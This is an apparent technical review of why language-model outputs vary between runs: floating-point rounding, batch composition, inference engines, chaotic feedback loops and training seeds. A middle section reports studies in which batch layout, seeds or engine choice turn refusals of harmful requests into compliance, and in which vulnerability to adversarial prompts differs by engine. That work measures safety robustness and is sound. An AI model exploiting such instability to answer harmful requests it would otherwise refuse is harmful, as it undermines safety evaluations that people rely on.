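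Most probabilities barely changed. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90 per cent had probabilities that stayed within 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, while roughly 1 per cent varied by 5 points. The large variations all affected tokens that were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, although the logits themselves varied about equally in all cases. The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains this. If the logit of a token with probability $p$ shifts by a small amount $\Delta z$, the probability changes by about

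$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A shift of 0.125 moves a probability of 50 per cent by about 3 points, which is how far the probability of "know" fell in Yuan's example. It moves a probability of 99 per cent by only about 0.1 points.

The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips. Fu's team measured each chip separately, so this doesn't show that the chips agreed with one another. The variation was also similar across four versions of Google's Gemma 3, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion weights. If models are equally exposed to rounding, one whose answers vary more probably has more near-ties or writes longer texts. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much a model's answers would vary.

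Fu's team found that probabilities varied more in large batches, while Yuan's team found that they varied more in small ones. Both results may be right, because Yuan's team compared machines with two and four GPUs at each batch size, whereas Fu's team used a single GPU and changed the other inputs in the batch.

### Differences between inference engines

Much larger differences can appear when the same weights run in different engines. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers treat as the reference, using the same GPU, prompts and 16-bit precision. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 per cent in transformers and 61.9 per cent in Ollama. Its answers in the two engines differed on 27 per cent of the problems.

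Rounding alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap. As *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes, Ollama runs on top of another engine, llama.cpp, and Pape's team found that llama.cpp alone scored 78.2 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from something that Ollama adds or sets differently. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings, such as how an engine adjusts logits before picking a token. For instance, an engine may discourage repetition by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Users can change such a setting if they know about it.

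Excluding Ollama, the scores on this test were within 5 points of each other. For the larger Qwen3 30B, the scores from all six programs were within a tenth of a point. The 16.6-point figure is therefore a good reason for caution when comparing published scores, but a poor estimate of the effect of rounding.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a narrower comparison, in which changing only the attention routine within a single engine altered the text for between 39 and 55 per cent of prompts. It also cites Pape's survey of machine-learning papers, which found that only about 36 per cent of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named the engine. Readers of the others can't find out which of these differences apply.

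### Deterministic inference in 2026

vLLM and SGLang now each have a mode, off by default, that uses batch-invariant kernels. According to an earlier version of vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, its mode required Nvidia GPUs of the H100 generation or newer. vLLM has since added support for older Nvidia GPUs and for chips from AMD and Intel, and a vLLM page for Huawei's hardware covers two Ascend product lines. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also describes a seed that users can set for each request to make answers repeatable even above temperature zero.

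The slowdown from deterministic inference has shrunk since the first experiment. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent, compared with the 61.5 per cent implied by Thinking Machines' times of 26 and 42 seconds. Developers use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and for reinforcement learning, where small numerical mismatches can disrupt training.

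On a shared server, one customer's need for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method for servers where every request needs a repeatable answer. Many fast kernels give results that depend on the size of the batch but not on a request's place in it. If the server controls the size, for example by padding small batches, it can use those kernels and still give repeatable answers. This raised output by 15 to 324 per cent compared with batch-invariant inference.

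These modes also guarantee less than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling inference deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random-number generator state produce logits that are identical to the last bit at every position both runs reach. This applies only to systems with the same weights, number formats, chip and software. Other requests, how the server splits a long prompt, and what it has stored must not affect the logits. The definition doesn't require correct answers or identical results on different kinds of chip.

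Qin's team then tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying each of these circumstances. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups passed every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with one particular attention routine, passed the batch-size test. But when it read a finished text all at once, the logits matched those from writing the text token by token in only 3 of 384 cases. With Gemma 3 4B, all four setups showed mismatches in every kind of test, including batch size. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and a difference in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. Still, anyone who relies on such a mode has to test it with the model they use.

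Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that it meets the definition, assuming, among other things, that the compiler for the GPU kernels is correct. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' normal modes.

Most customers of hosted models have no such guarantee. Thinking Machines writes that the answers of nearly all hosted language models vary with server load, and *LLM-42* describes deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. EigenAI is an exception, and its customers can check an answer by recomputing it. All 51 managed platforms among the 200 engines and services that Pape's team catalogued are proprietary, so their customers can't inspect the software or switch it to a deterministic mode themselves.

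### Refusals that change

A different wording for Feynman's birthplace is harmless. It would matter more if the same differences decided whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) asked three small models the same questions at temperature zero in batches of 1 to 32. An automatic scorer labelled the answers, for example as refusing or complying. The label changed in 0.51 per cent of comparisons on safety questions and 0.14 per cent on questions of knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. In the rest, the model had often phrased its refusal differently. This correction lowers the rate to about 0.16 per cent.

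An extension to 15 models found rates between 0 and 2.39 per cent by automatic scoring. Safety answers were no more likely to change than other answers, and changes from complying to refusing outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. In a further test that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards complying. With so few cases and such different results, there is no good evidence that batching makes models less safe in general. The best predictor of changed refusals was how often a model's text changed at all.

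Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases on one type of GPU. With vLLM's normal kernels, 22 labels changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels changed and every text was identical. This shows fairly directly that the order of additions can turn a refusal into an answer. The evidence is limited, though, because the three models in this test had between 1 and 3 billion weights and one person did all the reading.

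*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher rates. Four models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures, with a new seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each answer refused, complied or partly complied. At temperature 1, the verdict changed between seeds for 13 to 24 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where the seed should have no effect, it still changed for 5 to 12 per cent.

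Some of those changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer all five times for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81 changes that Larsen counted for this model at temperature zero. The judge was much more consistent for Llama 3.1 8B, with mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 requests, so most of that model's changes, which affected 5.1 per cent of the requests, were probably real differences between answers.

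Larsen's rates would be higher than Kadadekar's even without judge noise, because Larsen counts a request as changed if any one of five answers differs, includes a middle verdict of partial compliance that creates more borderline cases, and uses only harmful requests. The instability was concentrated in particular topics. Verdicts changed by far the most often on requests for copyrighted text and hardly ever on requests about self-harm.

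The choice of engine may matter more than the batch. Pape and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with adversarial prompts, which are designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and found that its vulnerability differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. As with the mathematics scores, the engines' default settings also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from rounding.

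Random sampling is a larger problem for safety evaluators than variation at temperature zero. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority answer from five runs 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. To learn how a model will handle customers' requests, an evaluator should use the same engine, settings and temperature as the customers' server, and ask each question several times.

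### The input that the user can't see

A language model can give a user two different answers at temperature zero even when the chip works properly and every addition follows the rules of its number format. The difference may come from the other requests in the batch and the contents of the server's storage, which are inputs missing from the user's description.

An operator who recorded which requests went into each batch, and what was in storage at the time, could replay the run and get the same bits, provided that the kernels use no atomic adds. A list of the requests alone wouldn't be enough, because a request that arrives a few milliseconds later may end up in a different batch. Arrival times depend on network delays and on when people press a key, so physical chance may play some part in them, but it has no further role once the server has put the batch together.

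Answers can also differ because the description leaves out the chip and the engine, but these stay the same from one request to the next. A researcher who runs a model locally can write down the chip, the engine and its settings, and another researcher can copy them. A customer of a hosted service usually can't find out what they are, and the company may change them without notice. With a fully deterministic mode, that customer still couldn't see other people's requests, but the answer would no longer depend on them.

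## How rounding differences grow inside language models

A rounding difference between two runs of a language model starts in the last digits of a number and usually stays there. Occasionally it changes a word in the output, and the two texts diverge from that point. Some researchers explain this growth with the mathematics of chaos, which fits some parts of a language model much better than others.

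### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by a fixed rule, such as the weather or a program that keeps taking its own output as input. Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state, with a difference of $d_0$ between them. After $n$ steps the difference is roughly

$$d_n \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda n}$$

The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate at which small differences grow. If it is negative, the differences shrink, as when two cups of coffee at different temperatures both cool to room temperature.

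With $\lambda = 0.1$, each step multiplies the difference by about 1.105. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, takes about 322 steps to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ and reach 10⁻². More precise arithmetic doesn't help much. Halving the initial error delays this by only 7 steps, and making it a thousand times smaller delays it by 69.

A chaotic system amplifies small differences exponentially while staying within bounds and never settling into a repeating cycle. Exponential growth alone isn't enough. Two savings accounts that start a penny apart and earn the same interest also drift apart exponentially, but both balances are easy to predict. A standard example of chaos is the rule that replaces $x$ with $4x(1-x)$, which keeps $x$ between 0 and 1. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.69, so a small difference doubles at each step on average. If two 64-bit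 calculations start one rounding error apart, their values are unrelated after about 50 steps.

There are two places in a running language model where differences could grow like this. Numbers pass through the network's layers one after another, and the model writes tokens one after another, each of which becomes input for the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats these as separate processes with separate clocks. (Its third clock is training.)

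### Growth from layer to layer

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026, *Numerical Instability and Chaos*) studied how a tiny disturbance changes as it passes through a model's layers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 general-knowledge questions and 100 harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on ten of each. Most tests used FP32.

A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In this Llama model the list has 4,096 entries. Islam's team added a small change of size $\varepsilon$ to the embedding $x$ in a chosen direction $v$. They then compared the final hidden states, the numbers from which the network computes its logits, by calculating

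$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x+\varepsilon v) - f(x)\rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the final hidden state, so $D$ is the factor by which the network magnified the change. In exact arithmetic, $D$ would approach a fixed value for each direction as $\varepsilon$ shrank. For the prompt "The capital of France is", that value is about 615 in the most sensitive direction and practically zero in the least sensitive.

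On a real computer, the result depended on the size of the change, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the signal-dominated regime, a change of 0.1 behaved much as calculus predicts, with large effects in sensitive directions and small effects in the others. In the chaotic regime, with a change of 10⁻¹⁰, the direction made hardly any difference, because rounding errors in the early layers outweighed the original change and later layers magnified those errors.

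Still smaller changes left the output identical to the last bit. In this constant regime, rounding removes the change before it can spread. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring FP32 numbers lie about 10⁻⁹ apart, so a much smaller change disappears as soon as the computer stores the number. Switching to BF16 or 64-bit arithmetic moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove the pattern.

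The team also increased the change in tiny steps and tracked the final hidden state. Most steps had no effect on it, and then a single step produced a jump, so a graph of the output looked like a staircase. The median ratio of output change to step size was exactly zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

Those means are large because they come from dividing rare jumps by extremely small steps. The largest drift over a series of steps was between 0.0001 and 0.015, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The gap between the two highest logits averaged 0.54 to 0.98. In three of the four groups, the smallest gap during the series equalled the average to four decimal places, and in the fourth it was 0.50 compared with 0.54. Greedy decoding picks a different word only if that gap closes completely, so on a typical prompt these disturbances were far too small to change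 the next word.

### Decision maps at a near-tie

Islam and colleagues altered the embedding for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits. They then laid a grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰ around that point and coloured each grid point black or white according to which token had the higher logit.

If the network computed exactly, such a tiny patch would show two plain areas separated by an almost straight line. The actual maps were speckled. Between 15 and 16 per cent of neighbouring points differed, and each map contained roughly 780 to 870 separate regions. Even directions to which the network should be almost insensitive produced the same pattern.

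The maps show that close to a tie, the smooth mathematical function that the weights define is not enough to predict which token will win. However, the team constructed this tie, and they acknowledge that the top token should have a clear lead with the unaltered prompt. The number of regions therefore can't be used to estimate how often near-ties occur or how often rounding changes a word in practice. Comparisons of real runs, such as those by Yuan's and Fu's teams, are much better evidence of how often rounding changes a word.

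The team's hypothesis about groups of cooperating AI agents goes further than the evidence. They cite studies in which 23 to 31 per cent of such systems' tasks failed or gave results that could not be reproduced, and their discussion says that rounding explains these rates. But they ran no multi-agent system, and agents can fail for many other reasons. (They also describe the thresholds at which the output first changes in one plane as spanning four orders of magnitude, although the numbers they print differ by a factor of four.)

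"Chaotic" only loosely describes a single pass through a network, because a Lyapunov exponent is an average over many steps and this Llama model has only 32 layers, after which the magnifying stops. There is also a smooth function underneath the rounding noise. A single measurement put the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction at more than 900, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. Averaging 100 measurements with slight random changes brought the estimate down to about 600, close to the true value of 615. Averaging works well for measuring sensitivity, but using it to generate text would take a lot of computation, and the averages from two different chips could still differ in their last digits.

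### What choosing a token does to a difference

In ordinary text generation, the choice of each token interrupts the growth of rounding differences. If two runs choose the same token, its embedding is identical in both, even if the logits differed in their last digits. Small differences remain in the stored results for earlier tokens, but they affect the text only if they eventually change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

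When a rounding difference changes which word the model picks, the two runs go from differing in the last digits of their numbers to differing by a whole word in one step. This is another case of growth in steps, with long stretches of no visible change, and it doesn't fit the smooth growth in the formula. From then on, the two runs are working on different texts, and the second text is no more wrong than the first.

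A Lyapunov exponent could still describe the average growth over many tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that if this exponent is positive, an early error will grow exponentially over the following tokens, but that nobody has measured the exponent for ordinary generation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies chaos theory to models that write out their reasoning. It compares attention to the stretching and folding that cause chaos in simple systems and calls the similarity "suggestive", though an analogy can establish little more than that.

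### A loop that feeds back averages

Some recent methods skip choosing a token. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds the network a blend of all the possible next tokens while the model reasons. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version of this loop, in which a difference of any size can pass from step to step.

The network reads a fixed prompt followed by a single embedding $x$ and returns a probability $p_t$ for every token $t$. The program then replaces $x$ with the average embedding of the next token,

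$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. If the network gives "it" a probability of 70 per cent and "there" 30 per cent, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "there". A change in the ninth decimal place of the probabilities therefore changes the next input too.

In this setup, each new blend replaces the last one in the same position. Ordinary text generation differs because a chatbot adds one definite token at a time to a growing text. Jones calls ordinary sampled generation "a different system" and does not claim that it is chaotic in this sense.

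Jones varied the temperature and steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. Taking the most probable token at each step turns the loop's behaviour into text. At some settings the loop repeated itself, for instance writing "The existence" paragraph after paragraph. At a nearby setting it switched irregularly between "The question" and "The existence" and never settled.

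How much one step magnifies a small difference depends on the reciprocal of the temperature, the distance between the embeddings of the competing tokens, and how strongly the network responds to its input. At a very high temperature, the reciprocal is so small that differences shrink. At a very low temperature, a single token usually has nearly all the probability, so the average hardly moves. In four long tests without steering, Jones found chaos at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with settings at which the loop repeated itself.

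Magnification at every step doesn't guarantee chaos. In one cycle of eight steps, each step stretched differences in some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21. But every difference shrank over the whole cycle, because later steps compressed the directions that earlier ones had stretched. This is another reason not to treat Islam's single-pass magnification factors as evidence that errors keep growing in the long run.

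### The batch test

To test whether rounding differences grow in this loop, Jones ran each loop twice from the same start and changed only the batch layout, which is the set of other calculations the GPU handled alongside it. The main test used the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 64-bit arithmetic. Jones counted two runs as separated once they differed by more than 1 per cent.

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Repeating loops that separated |
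|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, changing the layout altered the text in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of the 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the step their Lyapunov exponents implied. When the matrix sizes stayed the same, every pair of runs agreed to the last bit, so the rounding differences must have come from the layout.

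These results are good evidence that the exponent determines what happens to a rounding difference in this loop, but they depend on the high precision. In BF16, the runs separated within one or two steps at nearly every setting, including those where the loop repeated itself. This is expected, because neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart and the threshold for separation was 1 per cent.

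Experiments that feed a model its own output can also mislead. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a sharp transition that the researcher measured to three decimal places and could reproduce every time. The transition came from the experiment's design, not from any language model. The recommended check is to change the model while keeping the design fixed, then change the design while keeping the model fixed.

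Jones found chaos in models from three families, with random steering directions as well as meaningful ones, and with all 19 prompts tried on the smallest model. The chaotic share of the settings ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 per cent, depending on the prompt, but the chaotic settings for each of the other prompts overlapped with those of the original prompt by only 1 to 37 per cent. These results suggest that the models can produce chaos in such a loop, but that whether a particular temperature is chaotic depends on the prompt as well as the model.

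Jones, the study's sole author, directed AI agents that wrote and ran the code, carried out the experiments and drafted text. Jones reviewed the work and published the code and the failed attempts, but it would still be worth having another group repeat the main results.

### Do the differences reach the answers?

Jones also tested whether the batch layout affects answers when Soft Thinking runs with a growing text, as its designers intended. The models did 96 two-digit additions, first one at a time and then each in a batch with three others. At a temperature of 1, the layout changed 56 per cent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers. At a temperature of about 1.6, it changed 55 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's. With greedy decoding, it changed none of the smaller model's answers and 10 of the larger one's.

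The method worked badly at those temperatures. The smaller model got only 23 of the 96 sums right, and in nearly half of the cases where the larger model's answer changed, one of the two runs contained no number. At a temperature of about 2.5, the models got 90 and 96 sums right, and the batch layout did not change any answers.

In a further test, Jones stopped rounding differences from accumulating by overwriting the model's stored results and logits with those of a reference run before every soft step. The share of changed answers fell from 47 to 0.8 per cent in the smaller model and from 41 per cent to zero in the larger one. Fresh rounding differences at each step rarely changed an answer, so most of the changes must have come from differences that the loop carried forward.

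On 256 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got no more than 30 per cent right using Soft Thinking with its published settings, and changing the batch size altered 21 per cent of its answers. With ordinary greedy decoding and written-out reasoning, it got 89 per cent right, and changing the batch size altered 2.3 per cent. When Jones kept the Soft Thinking procedure but fed back only the most probable token instead of a blend of tokens, 17.6 per cent of the answers still changed, which the test could not distinguish from 21 per cent. The blending is therefore probably not the main cause of the changes, and a procedure that works poorly seems to be fragile with or without it.

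Models trained to reason did better, with 74 to 90 per cent of answers correct, but the layout still changed between 10 and 29 per cent of their answers. Nearly all these changes occurred when at least one run reached its length limit. When models finished a problem within the limits in both layouts, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with soft feedback and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. These figures may understate the layout's effect, because models are more likely to finish easy problems. In a smaller test with a longer limit, the layout still changed 8.6 per cent of one model's answers with soft feedback and 17.2 per cent with sampling.

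Jones found no sign that chaos in the fixed loop makes ordinary answers worse. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts for which its loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty. An engineer would learn more about a chatbot's reliability by asking it the same question several times than by measuring this exponent.

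### The case for unrepeatable runs

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) regard this variation as valuable. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, they suggest that it may bring language models closer to living things and may partly explain the models' surprising abilities.

Their argument begins with rounding errors and the changing order of calculations in large parallel computers, which the network chaotically amplifies into visible differences. Each run is then unrepeatable. They call such runs "mortal", extending a word Hinton used for weights tied to one device. An ordinary program can restart after a failure without losing anything, and in their view a system with nothing to lose has no stake in what happens to it. They also argue that if the starting conditions and the laws fix everything a system does, meaning cannot make any difference.

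Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that imitate living ones, want systems that keep producing new forms indefinitely. Karelin and colleagues also argue that such a system must be unpredictable in a way that nobody can reduce to simpler rules. They accept that unpredictability isn't enough and that the system must also make good use of it. As an example, they cite work on evolved robot controllers, in which noise during simulated training made the controllers more robust in the real world.

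Several steps of this argument are doubtful. The runs are not repeated in practice, but an operator who recorded the batches and the stored data could usually repeat them. It has not been established that chaos amplifies rounding differences in ordinary generation. Karelin and colleagues point out that indeterminism appeared at the same time as recent gains in performance, but larger models run on more parallel hardware, so scale could explain both. In the robot example, the researchers added the noise deliberately during training, and it could have come from a seeded generator.

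The point about meaning faces an older objection from debates about free will. If a model writes "Queens" rather than "New York City" because of how many other people are using the server, the choice doesn't depend on what the words mean. Undetermined events may leave room for something else to influence behaviour, but a rounding error doesn't itself make behaviour respond to meaning.

Karelin and colleagues also propose a test, under which randomness plays no constructive role if people can remove it without affecting how the system behaves. Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding differences between runs on a given setup, and this does affect behaviour in a literal sense, since the Feynman prompt then produced one text instead of 80. But removing the flicker from a screen also changes how the screen behaves, and that doesn't make the flicker constructive. The word "constructive" suggests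 a stricter test of whether the model loses anything useful.

No evidence so far suggests that it does. Test scores varied with rounding, but Yuan's team found that averages over many runs hardly depended on the configuration. In Jones's additions, the layout changed the most answers where the method worked badly and none where it worked well. None of these experiments measured novelty over a long period, so they don't refute the argument completely. For now, though, rounding differences fail the test that Karelin and colleagues set.

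### Deliberate sampling

Unlike rounding differences, random token sampling is deliberate. *Stochastic CHAOS*, written as a reply to Thinking Machines, defends it and opposes deterministic inference. The paper argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, so an evaluator who looks at only one answer per question learns little about the model.

One set of experiments tested 17 models on four standard benchmarks of language understanding, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. The researchers reworded the questions in ways that should not change the answer, then measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept when using one greedy answer or a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Claude kept 79 to 82 per cent of its accuracy with greedy decoding and 85 to 91 per cent with voting.

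A second set of experiments tested open models on sentiment and sarcasm in reviews and online comments. For most models, a vote over 16 samples was 8 to 22 points more accurate than the greedy answer. The gain was small when a model was almost certain or completely confused, and largest in between. For Llama 3 70B, the gain peaked at about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. These figures warrant some caution because the caption of the graph meant to show accuracy by number of samples still contains the word "Placeholder".

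Voting can help because correct answers may be common without being the greedy choice. Suppose a model picks the right one of two labels 60 per cent of the time. A majority of three independent samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

With nine samples, the figure rises to about 73 per cent. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 27 per cent. Sampling therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is the right one.

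One method gets a single attempt and the other gets ten or sixteen, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of sampling and voting. That benefit appears to be real, and greedy decoding cannot provide it because its answers would all be identical. But the experiments give no reason to avoid batch-invariant kernels. *Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes sampling from rounding at the beginning, but its experiments treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism those kernels provide. An operator can use the kernels while sampling with 16 different seeds and reproduce every answer later.

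Sampling passes the first half of Karelin's test, because removing it can make a model less accurate. It doesn't prevent runs from being repeated, however, since the draws usually come from a seeded generator. Drawing from physical noise instead wouldn't make the model more accurate, because a good generator gives the same spread of answers.

*Stochastic CHAOS* is also right that a single greedy answer can hide a danger. If a model answers a request harmfully 1 per cent of the time, 100 samples have about a 63 per cent chance of including a harmful answer, while greedy decoding may never produce one. Fixed seeds make such sampling more useful because an engineer can reproduce a harmful answer and look for its cause. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging.

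*Stochastic CHAOS* proposes "distributional reproducibility" instead of bit-identical outputs. This means that the proportions of different answers stay the same across seeds, chips and batches, even though individual answers vary. Under that standard, variation should reflect the model's own uncertainty and not numerical noise. The paper's position on rounding differences is therefore closer to that of Thinking Machines, which it explicitly opposes, than to that of Karelin and colleagues.

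## Training the same model twice

The rounding differences in the last two sections affect a finished model, whose weights no longer change. During training, every step changes the weights, so a small difference in one step can persist in the final weights. A developer who trains a model twice with the same code and data usually gets two different sets of weights. The two models tend to have almost the same average scores, but one may have an ability the other lacks. In some experiments, such models also differed in how much harmful text they produced.

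### What a training recipe leaves open

The code, the data and the learning rule don't fully determine the weights that training produces. The program also draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. A random seed fixes both, but two runs with the same seed can still produce numbers that differ in their last digits. This is because a common routine for the backward pass uses atomic adds, which can happen in a different order each run, and the order affects rounding.

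If $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, each training step has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, \xi_t)$$

where $\xi_t$ covers everything else that affects the step, such as which examples the program uses and how the arithmetic rounds. The result of one step is the starting point of the next. If two runs have slightly different weights after step 10, they compute slightly different gradients at step 11, and the weights may move further apart.

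Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the seed, the hardware and the order of operations, as Ma's team did on its healthy machines. This makes the run reproducible, but the choice of seed is arbitrary, and engineers can't tell from one run what another seed would have produced.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it can't reveal differences that show up only on other kinds of input.

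*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit this example: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The unicorn that can fly does sleep", which the second rule turns into "Can the unicorn that fly does sleep?"

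Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other, and in one setting 90 per cent of these favoured the correct rule. In that setting, the team trained 80 six-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, then tested them on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

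### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a difference can still change the result of training. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. Then they finished training both networks with the same data in the same order and with deterministic arithmetic, so that any difference between the finished networks came from that one change. Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories.

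Comparing two finished networks is harder than it sounds. The simplest measure is the distance between the two lists of weights, but networks with different weights can compute nearly the same thing. The team therefore also mixed the two lists in varying proportions and checked whether the mixtures still worked. If $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, the barrier between networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is

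$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\big[\,\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\,\big]$$

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.8. A barrier near zero means both runs reached essentially the same solution, while a high barrier means they reached separate ones.

A high barrier could simply result from the order of the neurons in each network. Neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, but mixing two networks whose neurons are in different orders produces nonsense. So the team used an algorithm to line up the neurons, then measured the barrier again. They also compared how the last block of each network represented the same pictures.

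Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier between the original network and the altered one. Lining up their neurons did not lower it, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, though a better alignment algorithm might still find a match. Their representations also differed, and averaging the two networks' outputs improved accuracy more when the representations were less alike, a sign that the networks made partly different mistakes.

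This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were runs that began with very small steps and enlarged them slowly. Combining the two reduced the sensitivity at the start but did not eliminate it.

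Despite the paper's title, the growth was not chaotic in the sense used in the previous section. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the growth curves looked nearly the same for changes of different sizes. The team did not test differences as small as a rounding error, but Ma's results with faulty chips suggest that those can spread too.

Pre-trained networks were far more stable than freshly initialised ones, as expected, because fine-tuning starts long after the sensitive phase. But longer pre-training did not always help. When the team fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, the version with the most pre-training was the least stable on two of five language tasks. OLMo, a more recent model with billions of weights, also became less stable with more pre-training when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

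### Fifty runs of the same recipe

Language models trained from scratch with different seeds mostly don't vary wildly, even though one altered weight can lead to a different network. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed determined the initial weights and how the program shuffled and packed the documents.

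At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all seeds, and the models learned at about the same pace. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, in which loss spiked during training and accuracy fell suddenly.

The individual answers varied more than the scores. To compare two models, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

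$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the models gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. $\kappa$ was about 0.5 from early in training to its end. If all four options are equally popular, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on 62.5 per cent of the questions. Someone who had tested one model could predict another's total score quite well, but not its answer to a particular question.

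These findings are compatible with those of Kwok's team because the two teams looked at different levels of detail. Two runs can have very different weights but almost equal average scores.

The team also measured gender bias, for example how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence. These scores varied considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, some of them short or badly written, rather than to real differences in bias. That may be right, but it leaves open whether bias itself depends on the seed.

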